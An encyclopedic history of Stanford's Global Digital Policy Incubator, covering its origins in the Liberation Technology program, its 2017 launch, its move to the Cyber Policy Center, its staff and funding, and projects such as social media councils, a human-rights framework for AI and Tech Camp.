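# The Stanford Global Digital Policy Incubator: founding, institutional home and history

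## How the program was founded at Stanford, 2009 to 2017

The Global Digital Policy Incubator (GDPi) is a small program at Stanford University that began work in 2017. It brings together governments, technology companies and civil society groups to work out how human rights and democratic values apply to digital technology. Eileen Donahoe, a lawyer and former US ambassador, was its executive director until she joined the US State Department in September 2023. The political scientist Larry Diamond was its principal investigator, the faculty member formally responsible for the project.

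Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI) contains several research centers, each with its own programs. GDPi began in one of these centers, the Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL), and after 2019 spent some years in another, the Cyber Policy Center. CDDRL's programs range from democracy in Taiwan to the management of oil wealth, according to the contents list of *Transforming Governance* (2010), its overview of the center. When GDPi began, Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, directed FSI, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama directed CDDRL. Diamond had directed CDDRL for more than six years, according to his biography in the center's *International Development*.

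### The Program on Liberation Technology

GDPi had a predecessor in the same center, the Program on Liberation Technology (LibTech). Diamond, political science professor Joshua Cohen and computer science professor Terry Winograd founded it in 2009, according to *Program on Liberation Technology at Stanford University* (Companys, 2010), a message to an academic mailing list. They wanted to find out how, "and to what extent", mobile phones, text messaging, blogs, GPS and the internet helped citizens to advance freedom, development and social justice.

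The founders wanted rigorous, applied research on technology in repressive settings, and despite the program's hopeful name, this included its use for repression as well as liberation. Patrick Meier, a doctoral student of Diamond's who was about to join as a visiting fellow, explained this in iRevolutions' *Is Ushahidi a Liberation Technology?* (2010). Meier worked with Ushahidi, software for mapping crisis reports. Diamond had cited it and the text-messaging tool FrontlineSMS in his *Journal of Democracy* article *Liberation Technology* (2010).

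LibTech held its first conference on October 11 and 12, 2010. More than 35 activists, scholars and practitioners came to Stanford to share research and discuss how such tools might promote democratic change in authoritarian regimes. Diamond thanked the technology entrepreneur Steve Kahng and the Bradley Foundation for their support, as CDDRL reported at the time.

CDDRL's founding announcement, *Hub for global digital policy launches at Stanford*, describes GDPi as "a successor to the LibTech program" that would let the Stanford team take a broader and more policy-oriented approach, incubating new ideas as well as doing research. Diamond added that social media and other digital tools were gaining power over politics and daily life almost monthly, and now posed growing challenges for human rights and security. The announcement does not mention the 2016 US election, which dominated the program's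 public launch a few months later. That launch was largely about what technology was doing to democracies, a change from LibTech's conference on how citizens used technology against authoritarian governments.

### Donahoe and the founding announcement

According to her Stanford profile, CDDRL's *Eileen Donahoe*, Donahoe was a technology litigator at Fenwick & West in Silicon Valley before she became a diplomat, and she holds a law degree from Stanford and a doctorate in ethics and social theory. President Obama appointed her the first US ambassador to the United Nations Human Rights Council in Geneva, where she served from March 2010 to October 2013. She helped shape the council's resolutions on abuses in Iran, Libya, Syria, Sri Lanka and North Korea. Hillary Clinton, who was secretary of state for most of that time, later credited her with helping to pass the first UN resolution on internet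 freedom.

She went from Geneva to Human Rights Watch as director of global affairs, where she represented the organization on human rights in foreign policy, with an emphasis on digital rights, cybersecurity and internet governance. By 2017 she had worked on these issues in both government and an advocacy group, and had earlier been a lawyer in the technology industry. GDPi planned to bring governments, advocacy groups and technology companies together.

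The announcement is undated, but it appears in a Freeman Spogli Institute news list next to an item about former FBI director James Comey's Senate testimony of June 8, 2017, which suggests a date around June 2017. Donahoe seems to have started earlier. *Eileen Donahoe Appointed as US Special Envoy and Coordinator for Digital Freedom*, an article on the trade site Potomac Officers Club, lists her as executive director from March 2017.

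CDDRL gave the new program the mission of helping to write norms for governing digital technology worldwide, in keeping with democracy, human rights and the rule of law. The center described it as a "multi-stakeholder" hub, a term from internet governance for arrangements in which companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments. The work fell into four areas:

- digital rights
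- digital security
- governance based on artificial intelligence
- transnational internet governance

CDDRL did not define them. The AI item is ambiguous. It literally means using AI to govern, but a reader today would more likely expect it to mean the governance of AI.

Donahoe would lead the program as executive director and adjunct professor, with Diamond as principal investigator. GDPi joined five other core research programs at CDDRL, and the center expected help from faculty at Stanford's law school, the business school's Center for Social Innovation, the Stanford Cyber Initiative and the Center for Internet and Society. Quarterly workshops and an annual global conference were to be "the foundation for GDPi's work in the coming year". An undated CDDRL activities page repeats both commitments and adds a more ambitious one, to develop policy proposals with a real chance of adoption and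 build alliances of companies, governments and civil society groups behind them. These were plans, so they don't show how many workshops took place.

Stanford's current profile of Donahoe calls her GDPi's "co-founder" but names no other founder. The announcement did not use the word "co-founder". In it, Diamond said he was delighted that she had "agreed to join CDDRL", which reads more like a recruitment. Diamond is the obvious candidate for the other founder, because *Clinton launches CDDRL's Global Digital Policy Incubator*, a Freeman Spogli Institute notice from autumn 2017, described him and Donahoe as leading the initiative together.

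### Old rights, new conditions

In an undated mission statement, the Global Digital Policy Incubator (GDPi) described its guiding question as how to help governments and technology companies set norms, policies and processes that let society enjoy technology's benefits for economic growth and human rights "while protecting against the downside risks". GDPi said it would reinforce existing international human rights law and international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and take the lead in working out how they apply in digital settings.

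Donahoe went further in her introduction to the Global Digital Policy Incubator's report on its public launch, published some months after the event. She called democratic values and universal human rights "sacrosanct", but argued that the texts that express them, such as the US Bill of Rights and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the legal doctrine for applying them no longer met the needs of a digitized society. She saw the core challenge as keeping the values while finding a way to "rearticulate them for our new context".

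Donahoe's example was the large internet platform. Its algorithms affect what people read and its terms of service limit what they may say, but users cannot hold it accountable the way citizens can hold a government accountable. She argued that until someone settled whether such a platform is a public square or private property, it would remain unclear who should make the rules for speech there and what values those rules should reflect.

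She also saw a danger that frightened governments and well-meaning companies might damage rights "in the name of protecting democracy". The hard part of the program's task is applying old rights to new cases without narrowing them. This can be done, but anyone who restates a right may narrow it, and several speakers at the launch were ready to do so.

### The launch of October 6, 2017

The launch lasted a full day, with three panels in Encina Hall followed by Clinton's keynote in Cemex Auditorium. The student magazine Stanford Politics (2017) put her audience at over 500, and ABC7 News' *Hillary Clinton talks cyber security at Stanford* (2017) put it at about 500. Global Digital Policy Incubator's *GDPI Launch Conference Report* gives a figure of over 600, which covers everyone who attended any part of the day. It also counts seventeen panelists, which is correct counting the three moderators.

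| Panel | Moderator | Panelists |
|---|---|---|
| When Freedom of Expression Conflicts with Democracy | Larry Diamond | Timothy Garton Ash (Oxford and the Hoover Institution), Francis Fukuyama (CDDRL), Brittan Heller (Anti-Defamation League), Ieva Kupce Ilves (formerly Latvian defense ministry), Justine Isola (Facebook) |
| When Information Becomes the Weapon | Michael McFaul | Toomas Ilves (former president of Estonia), Mike Brown (former chief executive of Symantec), Denis McDonough (former White House chief of staff), Nicole Wong (former US deputy chief technology officer) |
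| Digital Platforms & Democratic Responsibility | Larry Kramer (Hewlett Foundation) | Juniper Downs (YouTube), Daphne Keller (Stanford Center for Internet and Society), Andrew McLaughlin (Higher Ground Labs), Nick Pickles (Twitter), Mike Posner (New York University) |

GDPi's own report on the day dates from February 2018, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's project page, *The Deteriorating Health of the Digital Information Ecosystem and Its Deleterious Effects*. The report's panel summaries seldom attribute opinions by name, so the transcripts and the signed essays in its annex are the clearest evidence of who held which view.

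Garton Ash opened the panel on free expression by listing ten threats to the quality of democratic debate, including the quantity of material, impersonation by bots, algorithms that favor what spreads over what is true, and the tendency of platforms to become monopolies. He said it was not well established where echo chambers exist or how strong they are, and that researchers could not find out without Facebook's data.

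The panel then debated Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which the Bundestag had passed that June. It imposes steep fines on platforms that fail to remove "clearly unlawful" speech, including hate speech, within 24 hours. Panelists warned against such laws, and several preferred that companies regulate themselves, though they admitted this is hard at Facebook's scale. One speaker added that opponents of the German law would need "a much more credible story" about what platforms and governments were doing instead.

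Ieva Ilves disagreed with the preference for self-regulation. In her essay for the Global Digital Policy Incubator, she wrote that Latvia had left its Russian-language media alone in the 1990s. The government knew that Moscow financed much of it, but officials wrongly trusted the free market and European values to correct the problem. She expected Europe to regulate platforms, badly at first, and to learn from the mistakes. She also cited research by NATO's strategic communications center in Riga, which found that bots had generated 84% of the Russian-language and 46% of the English-language social media discussion of the alliance's deployments in the Baltic states and Poland. She asked whether anyone was defending freedom of speech for bots. That is a fair question, but bots are the easy part of the problem, and the German law concerned things that people write.

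Speakers on the panel about information as a weapon agreed that government had to do more against foreign propaganda but disagreed about what to do. Some favored "hack-backs", counterattacks on an intruder's systems, by both US agencies and private companies. Others wanted better defenses, such as encryption requirements and two-factor authentication. Brown, who had run a large security company, opposed corporate hack-backs in his essay. He wrote that they were illegal and that legalizing them "would create anarchy", so the response to a hostile state had to come from the US government. One person suggested a digital Geneva Convention to protect civilians from hacking in peacetime, but others objected that Russia and China might not comply while democracies would feel bound. The panel found more promise in visa restrictions, sanctions, money-laundering rules and better ways to trace attacks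 to their source.

Brown also thought it irresponsible not to block Chinese and Russian state news agencies when those governments were known to be behind the material. This proposal to defend democracy by restricting what citizens may read is a direct example of the risk described in Donahoe's introduction.

Panelists disagreed most sharply on the third panel, which reached no consensus on how far platforms should police falsehoods. The company representatives warned against giving private firms "state-like" duties. They argued that a platform required to check the truth of posts before letting them spread would delay reports of human rights violations, and that one facing liability would remove too many posts. Panelists from universities, civil society and government replied that the platforms already curated what people saw and had done too little about disinformation.

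Kramer, the moderator, made the fullest case for change. In his essay, he argued that legal rights rest partly on assumptions that go unstated because they are true at the time. Nineteenth-century accident law suited horses and carriages, and courts had to rethink it when cars arrived. American ideas of free speech likewise developed when someone who invented a lurid story about the president could reach almost no one, because editors at the *New York Times* or CBS would not run it. Social media removed that check. Kramer wanted platforms to curate content as editors once did, which the First Amendment does not forbid because it restricts only government. He also wanted a debate on whether government might regulate platforms in ways it could not regulate newspapers.

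An unsigned thread of 22 social media posts, printed directly after Kramer's essay, lists the drawbacks of such proposals. Many of the proposals would give platforms more control over users' speech, which the writer thinks hurts marginalized people most. Requiring filters or large teams of monitors would also entrench the biggest companies, because only they could afford them. The writer was discouraged because most fixes looked either easy but weak or nearly impossible. Kramer shows convincingly that an old balance can stop working, but does not show who could be trusted to strike a new one, which is mostly what the thread's objections are about.

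Clinton's keynote had a different center of gravity. She spoke mainly about Russian interference in the 2016 election, in words that gave The Stanford Daily's *'This is a new kind of Cold War'* its headline, and made five recommendations:

- stronger cybersecurity, with a doctrine that treats a cyberattack on vital infrastructure as an act of war
- enforcement of the sanctions on Russia that Congress had passed
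- disclosure rules for online political advertising like those for television, and a ban on foreign political ads
- an independent commission on the events of 2016, with a full accounting from Facebook, Twitter and Google
- a campaign against fake news, including the teaching of critical thinking to young children

Most of this concerned national security and election law, with little on how to restate a right. Clinton came closer to GDPi's subject in the conversation with Donahoe that followed. Asked what she hoped for from Stanford's students, she said technology leaders disagreed about whether artificial intelligence was a danger, and somebody had to organize that debate, "to be a referee, an umpire". She suggested that Stanford develop a standard way to measure a technology's benefits against its harms, and called the new program "a very good start".

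## Its place in the university, staff and money, 2018 to 2023

### From CDDRL to the Cyber Policy Center

GDPi spent about two years at CDDRL before it moved. In 2018, GDPi and Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation published a report on free expression online, and the blog Democracy Digest still described GDPi as part of CDDRL in its coverage. In June 2019, FSI opened the Cyber Policy Center, with GDPi as one of its first four programs. The center's founding co-directors were Nathaniel Persily, a professor at Stanford Law School, and Dan Boneh, a computer scientist who also co-directed Stanford's Computer Security Lab.

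Boneh and Persily gave the opening remarks at a day-long launch conference on June 6, according to its program, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Securing Our Cyber Future* (2019). The center also released a report by Stanford scholars with 45 recommendations for protecting the 2020 US election. Michael McFaul, still FSI's director, spoke about preventing further foreign interference, which had also been the main concern of Clinton's keynote at GDPi's launch.

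By 2021 the Stanford Cyber Policy Center had added two more programs, according to *The Cyber Policy Center Turns Two* (2021), a review of its first two years.

| Program | Joined | Subject | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Policy Incubator | At opening | Norms and laws that uphold human rights and democratic values in digital technology | Eileen Donahoe, Larry Diamond |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | At opening | Abuse of the internet, especially social media | Alex Stamos |
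| Program on Democracy and the Internet | At opening | Effects of digital technology on democracy | Nathaniel Persily, Rob Reich, Francis Fukuyama |
| Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance | At opening | Global competition over technology, including the DigiChina project on Chinese digital policy | Andrew Grotto |
| Program on Platform Regulation | By 2021 | Laws governing internet platforms and their effects on users' rights | Daphne Keller |
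| Social Media Lab | By 2021 | Psychology of social media use | Jeff Hancock |

The center did not explain in this review why GDPi had left CDDRL. The most likely reason is subject matter. GDPi had worked alongside programs on democracy and development in general at CDDRL, while everyone at the new center worked on technology. Some of that work overlapped with GDPi's. The Program on Democracy and the Internet wanted digital technology to "support rather than subvert democracy", a goal close to GDPi's own, and Keller, who had been a panelist at GDPi's launch, now ran a separate program on the questions her panel had debated. GDPi was more distinctive in its focus on international human rights law and its habit of bringing governments, companies and activists together. The center's example of GDPi's recent work was a four-day conference on digital activism and authoritarian governments in the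 Middle East, while its examples for the Internet Observatory and the Program on Democracy and the Internet were studies of the 2020 election.

The new center also had its own managers. In the institute's annual report for 2018–19, McFaul introduced Kelly Born as the center's executive director, David Havasy as associate director of operations and Marietje Schaake as international policy director. The Freeman Spogli Institute (2019) listed "digital democracy and human rights," which GDPi had been founded around, as one of the center's five subjects, along with cybersecurity, election security, misinformation and emerging technologies.

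Diamond and Donahoe kept their positions, and Diamond was still principal investigator in September 2023, when the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Eileen Donahoe Appointed by White House as Inaugural Special Envoy and Coordinator* (2023) announced Donahoe's departure for government. The program's stated purpose also stayed the same. The mission statement in Global Digital Policy Incubator's *Our Mission* names the Cyber Policy Center as the program's host but otherwise matches the CDDRL version almost word for word.

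Diamond also kept a formal position at CDDRL. His biography in Global Digital Policy Incubator's *GDPI People* lists him among CDDRL's core faculty and describes GDPi as "based at FSI's Cyber Policy Center". Donahoe's connection to CDDRL in these years is harder to document. Her biography on the same page places her and GDPi at CDDRL, but it was written after she had left government, when the program was again based there. Fukuyama also held roles in both centers, as director of CDDRL and one of the leaders of the Program on Democracy and the Internet. GDPi therefore stayed connected to the people who had started it after it moved to the new center.

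### The agreement with the law school

The Cyber Policy Center later became a joint initiative of FSI and Stanford Law School. Jenny Martinez, the law school's dean, said the partnership would strengthen faculty research and let students work more closely on technology policy. Persily expected it to bring law faculty and the center's staff together and attract students from across the university. The school promised additional support but gave no amount, and said the pandemic had delayed some of the center's need for "greater infrastructure".

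The agreement has no exact public date. The law school's announcement and a shorter version for its alumni, *Stanford Cyber Policy Center Becomes Joint SLS FSI Initiative*, are both undated. The center's 2021 review describes it as part of FSI and does not mention a partnership with the law school, so the agreement probably came later that year or afterwards. It was in force by the time Project Liberty, an organization that promotes changes in how the internet is run, announced a partnership with Stanford, since that announcement calls the center "a joint center". The announcement also quotes Marc Tessier-Lavigne as Stanford's president, an office he left at the end of August 2023, so the agreement probably dates from between mid-2021 and August 2023. The law school's remark about the pandemic fits the earlier part of that range better but is not conclusive.

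In 2017, CDDRL had expected law school faculty to help with GDPi, and the agreement formally backed that plan. The law school listed GDPi among the center's six programs but announced no new post, course or project for it. Diamond and Donahoe continued to lead the program.

### A small staff

GDPi employed few people besides Donahoe. The best evidence about them is on other organizations' pages, which sometimes give dates that Stanford's pages lack.

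Jan Rydzak was a research scholar and associate director for program at GDPi when he wrote a commentary on Sri Lanka's social media shutdown after the terrorist attacks of spring 2019, according to Civil Beat's *Jan Rydzak*. He argued that such shutdowns fuel violence and cut people off from news and family. His doctoral research at the University of Arizona was on a similar subject, how internet shutdowns affect protest. At GDPi he studied disinformation, new models of content moderation and the human rights risks of badly deployed or badly regulated technology, according to New America's *Jan Rydzak*. He left in 2019 for Ranking Digital Rights, which assesses how well technology companies respect their users' rights. Ranking Digital Rights' *Dr. Jan Rydzak* gives only the year he arrived, so he may have left just before GDPi's move to the Cyber Policy Center or some months after it.

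Megan MacDuffee Metzger was associate director for research, according to her Carnegie Endowment author page, *Megan Metzger*. The page lists one piece by her, dated November 15, 2019, in a collection on manipulated media in elections. That year she also wrote an article on artificial intelligence and human rights with Donahoe for the *Journal of Democracy*. The date of the Carnegie piece suggests that she was still at GDPi after the move, although an author page can still list a job after it has ended.

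Tracy Navichoque, the program manager, had previously managed membership and education at the Los Angeles World Affairs Council and had been a Fulbright scholar in Uruguay, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's undated profile, *Tracy Navichoque*. The file name of her portrait in Freeman Spogli Institute's *Tracy Navichoque* labels it a screenshot from February 27, 2020, which suggests that she held the job around then but does not show when she started.

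The program's running list of its work, *GDPI What's New*, adds some earlier names. Roya Pakzad wrote with Donahoe about a June 2018 event on AI that GDPi held with the XPRIZE Foundation, and later with Rydzak about the West Coast launch of *Freedom on the Net* 2018, an annual survey of internet freedom. Anna Mitchell and Diamond wrote an article for *The Atlantic* on surveillance in China. The list gives neither Pakzad nor Mitchell a job title, and being on it does not prove employment at GDPi, since it also includes an opinion piece by Sam Wineburg, a Stanford education professor. Pakzad probably held a position there, given her repeated work on GDPi events, but her title and dates remain unclear.

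The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *People*, an undated staff list that is no longer current, gives the clearest picture of the team's relative size. It includes people from the Program on Platform Regulation and the Social Media Lab, so it is later than the center's opening, and it still has Donahoe as executive director, so it should predate September 2023. Three people on it have GDPi titles: Diamond, Donahoe and Navichoque. Fourteen have Internet Observatory titles, including five fellows and a chief technical officer. Six have titles at the Program on Democracy and the Internet, not counting its three leaders, who appear under other titles.

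Neither Metzger nor Rydzak is on the list. If the list was complete, GDPi had lost both associate directors and not replaced them, leaving one program manager to support the executive director and a professor with several other jobs. The larger center may have helped by sharing its operations staff, but the list does not show how they divided their time. The staff count also leaves out Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator who was a GDPi visiting scholar and was still there in that role when Donahoe left. He wrote regularly for the program from about early 2022, when his work begins to appear often in its list of publications.

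### Who paid

Money reached this part of Stanford through a university-wide initiative that predated GDPi, through the Cyber Policy Center, and through GDPi itself. There is good evidence about the initiative's funding, partial evidence about the center's, and almost none about GDPi's.

The university-wide money came from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. In November 2014 it gave Stanford, MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, $15 million each for new programs on cybersecurity policy (Schaffhauser, 2014, *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy*). Stanford's share went to the university-wide Stanford Cyber Initiative. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then director of FSI, was one of the initiative's founders, according to Alexandra Bourdillon of The Stanford Daily. The Hewlett Foundation's record of the grant, *Stanford University*, lists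 a term of 36 months and two themes: security and trustworthiness, and "governance, values, and the public interest". The second theme, which included the ethics of cyberspace, is close to what GDPi later took up.

A three-year grant awarded in November 2014 would have ended in November 2017, a month after GDPi's public launch and well before the Cyber Policy Center opened. But the Hewlett Foundation credits the grant with helping to create the Cyber Initiative "and later the Cyber Policy Center", presumably because the center grew out of the earlier work. The center's page about the initiative lists 32 research projects, 48 faculty researchers and $4,654,800 in research funding distributed. Even if all that money came from Hewlett, it would be less than a third of the grant.

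The Hewlett Foundation's later general grants to the center were much smaller. In October 2020 the foundation gave $53,000 for a redesigned website and a series of policy briefings, and in July 2022 it gave $100,000 in general support for a year. It made a separate grant to the Internet Observatory.

GDPi had personal connections to Hewlett. Larry Kramer, the foundation's president and a former dean of Stanford Law School, moderated the panel on platforms at GDPi's launch, and CDDRL had named the Cyber Initiative as a source of faculty help for the new program. A Hewlett grant to GDPi would therefore have been unsurprising, but these connections are not evidence of one.

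In its 2021 review, the center thanked fourteen supporters:

- **Foundations and other nonprofits:** the Charles Koch Foundation, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Ford Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation, the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), the Internet Society and Omidyar Network
- **US government bodies:** the Department of Defense, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Science Foundation
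- **Companies:** Cognizant and Felicis Ventures
- **Other parts of Stanford:** the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society

The center did not say how much each funder had given or which programs received the money. At least two are known to have paid for other programs, so the center's funders did not necessarily fund GDPi. The Ford Foundation approved $350,000 in July 2020 for DigiChina to translate and explain Chinese policy research over two years. Craig Newmark Philanthropies gave the Internet Observatory $5 million to help recruit nearly a dozen people, according to the gift announcement reproduced in LittleSis' *Stanford Internet Observatory and Stanford Cyber Policy Center have/had a hierarchical relationship*. That gift largely explains why the Observatory had so many more staff than GDPi. There is no comparable evidence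 about where the Koch Foundation's or the Defense Department's money went, and no reason to assume that either paid for GDPi.

ICNL is the supporter with the clearest link to GDPi, because the two jointly ran Tech Camp, a training course for civil society activists. It is unclear who paid for the course. In its call for applications, ICNL (2021) offered it free of charge but did not name a funder. Applicants had to live and work in countries eligible for official development aid, a common condition in projects funded from foreign aid budgets, so an unidentified government donor is possible. By September 2023 Tech Camp had also awarded 13 grants for participants' own projects, but FSI did not say who funded them.

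No grant made to GDPi by name has been found. The program may still have had outside money, since foundations often record a gift under the name of the university or center that receives it, and private donors may not announce their gifts. Stanford could also have paid for some or all of GDPi itself. There is no public account of GDPi's budget, or of who paid Donahoe and her staff.

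## What the program did under Donahoe, 2018 to 2023

With so few staff, GDPi did most of its work in these years with partners. Much of it concerned who should make the rules for speech on privately owned platforms, a question the launch panels had left unsettled. In GDPi's joint 2018 report on free expression online, L. E. Strickling and J. F. Hill wrote that participants in a real multi-stakeholder process make the decisions themselves instead of advising someone else. The process must also be open to many kinds of groups, publish its documents and work by consensus. ARTICLE 19's 2019 consultation paper, *The Social Media Councils*, borrowed this account for a body that GDPi had by then helped to plan.

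### The social media councils meeting

ARTICLE 19, a London organization that defends freedom of expression, first proposed social media councils in March 2018. It modeled them mainly on press councils, which news organizations fund to hear complaints about their journalism. David Kaye, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, endorsed the proposal a month later. On February 1 and 2, 2019, GDPi, ARTICLE 19 and Kaye held a working meeting at Stanford to test the idea. Academics, civil society groups, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube attended. Facebook had announced in November 2018 that it would create its own "oversight board", and it had published a draft charter weeks before the meeting.

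The proposal combined national councils, a global code of principles and a global association, according to *Social Media Councils*, the Global Digital Policy Incubator's summary of the meeting's report. Each national council would hear appeals against platforms' content decisions. All the councils would follow the code, which was drawn from international human rights standards, but each would apply it to local circumstances. The association would link the councils and set best practices for them.

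A user whose post had been removed would first appeal to the platform. If that failed, the user could complain to the national council, which would decide whether the removal met human rights standards. ARTICLE 19's *Social Media Councils* (2021) explains that the council could call for an apology, a right of reply or the return of the post, but could not impose a fine. Its decisions would not be legally binding, but platforms would promise in advance to carry them out in good faith and would pay at least part of the council's costs. ARTICLE 19 admitted that this would leave companies some freedom to decide what compliance meant.

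In their report on the meeting, the organizers argued that the councils would benefit everyone. Platforms would get outside advice on hard cases and more legitimacy for their decisions, courts would have fewer disputes to settle, and users would better understand how moderation worked. Participants strongly agreed that regulation of online content should be compatible with international standards on free expression. GDPi also reported "many converging ideas" on the value of the councils. But the agreement was very general, and supporters of the councils had brought the participants together.

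The main dispute was between the hosts. GDPi wanted a single global council, while ARTICLE 19 wanted national ones, except where a government or another powerful interest could easily capture them. ARTICLE 19 thought people in a country would best understand its languages, history and politics. The usual argument for a global council is that the platforms are global and need a consistent standard.

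People also disagreed about whether to create a global council that only gave advice or national councils that ruled on individual complaints. ARTICLE 19 considered the two compatible and put both to a public consultation that ran until the end of September 2019. ARTICLE 19 also asked whether councils should apply international law directly or through a special code, and whether they should cover all content or only one type, such as hate speech.

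Another proposal was for councils to review governments' demands that platforms remove content. A council could then publicly support a company that refused an order violating human rights. *Platform-Proofing Democracy* (Kettemann and Fertmann, 2021), which draws on the meeting's report, says some companies liked the idea in 2019 but nobody took it further. ARTICLE 19 opposed it, arguing that only an independent court should issue or review such orders. The principle is sound, but it doesn't help users much in countries without independent courts, where a council's support might have mattered most.

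The sharpest criticism came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights organization friendly to ARTICLE 19. EFF feared that councils would either legitimize "a profoundly broken system" or become a global speech police. It asked who would choose and pay the members, and how councils would pick cases from millions of decisions. EFF wanted councils to advise platforms and check whether platforms followed their own rules, without imposing one policy on all of them. It also preferred national councils. The fear of a speech police applies most to the global council that GDPi favored, though that council would be less dangerous if it could only advise.

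The meeting produced a report and an idea that others took up. In its consultation paper, ARTICLE 19 suggested that UN and regional free speech experts could work with it and GDPi to hold an international conference to adopt the global code. By October 2021, ARTICLE 19 was proposing that a new council in Ireland write such a code as one of its first tasks, so the conference had evidently not produced one.

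The most concrete attempt to set up a council was in Ireland, where the main platforms had their European headquarters and which was used to self-regulation. ARTICLE 19 held online talks with companies, journalists, regulators and others from March 2020 to July 2021. It proposed a board of 13 directors, with two from social media companies, five from other interested groups and six independents. The talks ended with a recommendation to form a working group. ARTICLE 19 did not mention GDPi as a participant in the talks, and it is unclear whether the Irish council ever opened.

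Policymakers also showed interest. A Canadian commission recommended a council to advise the regulator, and members of the European Parliament proposed a "European Social Media Council" during work on the EU's Digital Services Act. Kaye's successor, Irene Khan, urged companies to explore the idea. But HIIG (2023), a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, found that most platform companies had avoided setting up a council and that larger councils made decisions less effectively, even if their size made them more legitimate. This is a problem for any council meant to represent the whole world.

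Facebook, now Meta, was the exception. Its Oversight Board says in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* that it has issued decisions since January 2021 and brought about changes to Meta's policies and enforcement. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its general recommendations do not. Kettemann and Fertmann called it the first important example of a social media council, though they warned against treating it as the model. The board is global, as GDPi wanted, but it covers only one company, and ARTICLE 19 had specified a body independent of any particular company. The Stanford meeting did not prompt the board's creation, because Facebook had already announced it. In *Social Media Councils*, an undated campaign page, ARTICLE 19 still calls for the creation of an independent council.

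### The case for human rights law as a framework for AI

In April 2019, two months after the meeting, GDPi's executive director and its associate director for research made a similar appeal to existing rights standards, this time for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*, Donahoe and Metzger (2019) argued that international human rights law was a better basis for governing AI than new ethical codes.

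There were already many such codes. Google and Microsoft had published their own principles, and researchers and nonprofit groups had written others. Donahoe and Metzger thought these efforts were useful but incomplete. Each dealt with part of the problem, and none had any authority over organizations that had not helped to write it. They argued that human rights law had four advantages:

- It starts from human dignity, so it judges a technology by its effects on people.
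- It covers most of the harms that worried the public about AI.
- It divides responsibility between governments and companies.
- It already has wide international acceptance.

For the second point, they matched problems with AI to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948.

| Articles | Right | Problem with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal protection and nondiscrimination | Biased data and unfair automated decisions |
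| 3 | Life and personal security | Autonomous weapons and a race to develop them |
| 8 to 11 | Effective remedy and due process | Decisions that people cannot understand or challenge |
| 12 | Privacy | Loss of control over personal data |
| 19 | Freedom of expression | Algorithms that moderate posts and select what people see |
| 20 and 21 | Association, assembly and democratic participation | Effects on civic groups and elections |
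| 23 and 25 | Work and an adequate standard of living | Workers who lose their jobs to automation |

The Declaration is broad, as the table shows, but a right to privacy, for example, establishes that personal data matters without specifying how much of it a hospital may use to train a diagnostic system. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek made a similar criticism of human rights law in content moderation, which ARTICLE 19 quoted in 2021. She wrote that the law requires restrictions on speech to be necessary but gives a platform's lawyers little guidance beyond that. Donahoe and Metzger accepted that working out how to apply the principles to AI would take more effort, but thought it better to start from principles that states had already accepted.

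Donahoe and Metzger's argument about international acceptance was partly tactical. Governments interpret human rights very differently and none complies fully, but even those that violate rights often defend themselves in the language of rights. Given the political trends of the time, they doubted that a new global agreement on AI would contain equally strong commitments. They also cited a 2012 UN Human Rights Council resolution affirming that people have the same rights online as offline. This appears to be the one Clinton credited Donahoe with helping to pass.

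An obvious objection is that human rights treaties bind states, while private companies develop much of the AI in use. Donahoe and Metzger's answer has two parts. First, a state must not only avoid violating rights but also protect people from violations by others, including companies, and make sure that victims have an effective remedy. A government that lets a company's hiring software discriminate may be failing in this duty.

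Second, they relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted in 2011. Under these principles, states keep the legal duty to protect human rights, but companies have a responsibility to respect them. A company should assess how its products affect human rights, consult the people concerned, reduce the risks, publish what it has done and remedy violations involving its products.

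This explains who is responsible better than it explains how to enforce that responsibility. The state's duty is legally binding, but it helps only where a government is willing and able to regulate the company. The Guiding Principles address companies directly, but they are "soft law", without the binding force of a treaty, and a company can ignore them much as it can ignore an ethical code. They do, however, apply to every business, whether or not it has signed anything, and they give governments and critics a common standard for judging it. Donahoe and Metzger called for "clear consequences" when governments or companies failed to comply, but did not design a system to impose them. A social media council would have been a limited mechanism of this kind, but it too would have depended on companies' consent.

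Their practical proposals included more openness about decision-making algorithms and more care by governments when buying AI. They also supported "human rights by design", which means assessing a product's effects on rights during its development. They wanted human rights education for technologists and technical education for policymakers.

The article also shows that by 2019 Donahoe was putting more weight on defending what already existed than she had at GDPi's launch. At the launch she had said that the texts expressing human rights no longer met the needs of a digital society, but now she and Metzger wrote that there was "no need to reinvent the wheel". The two positions are compatible if the principles stay the same and only their application changes.

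### Tech Camp

Donahoe and Metzger had called for human rights and technical education. GDPi provided some of it through Tech Camp, a course it ran with ICNL for activists who defend "civic space", the freedom to associate, assemble and speak that civil society groups need to do their work.

The first camp ran from February 2 to 4, 2020, according to the Global Digital Policy Incubator's *Digital Tech Camp*. Twenty-five participants from the Global South attended, and the speakers included Donahoe, Diamond and Kaye. The participants studied technologies from machine learning to blockchain, discussed how governments might regulate them, and planned how to raise these issues at home.

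ICNL's Innovation Fund then awarded ten grants for participants' projects. *Taking a Rights-based Approach to Emerging Technology*, an article in ICNL's 2019–2020 annual report, describes three of them. Transparencia Brasil was training an algorithm to search government websites for uses of AI and assess the risks to human rights. SOCH Nepal was drafting a model law on AI through workshops with different interest groups. The Zaina Foundation in Tanzania had trained 50 women human rights defenders in digital security so they could monitor the October 2020 elections safely.

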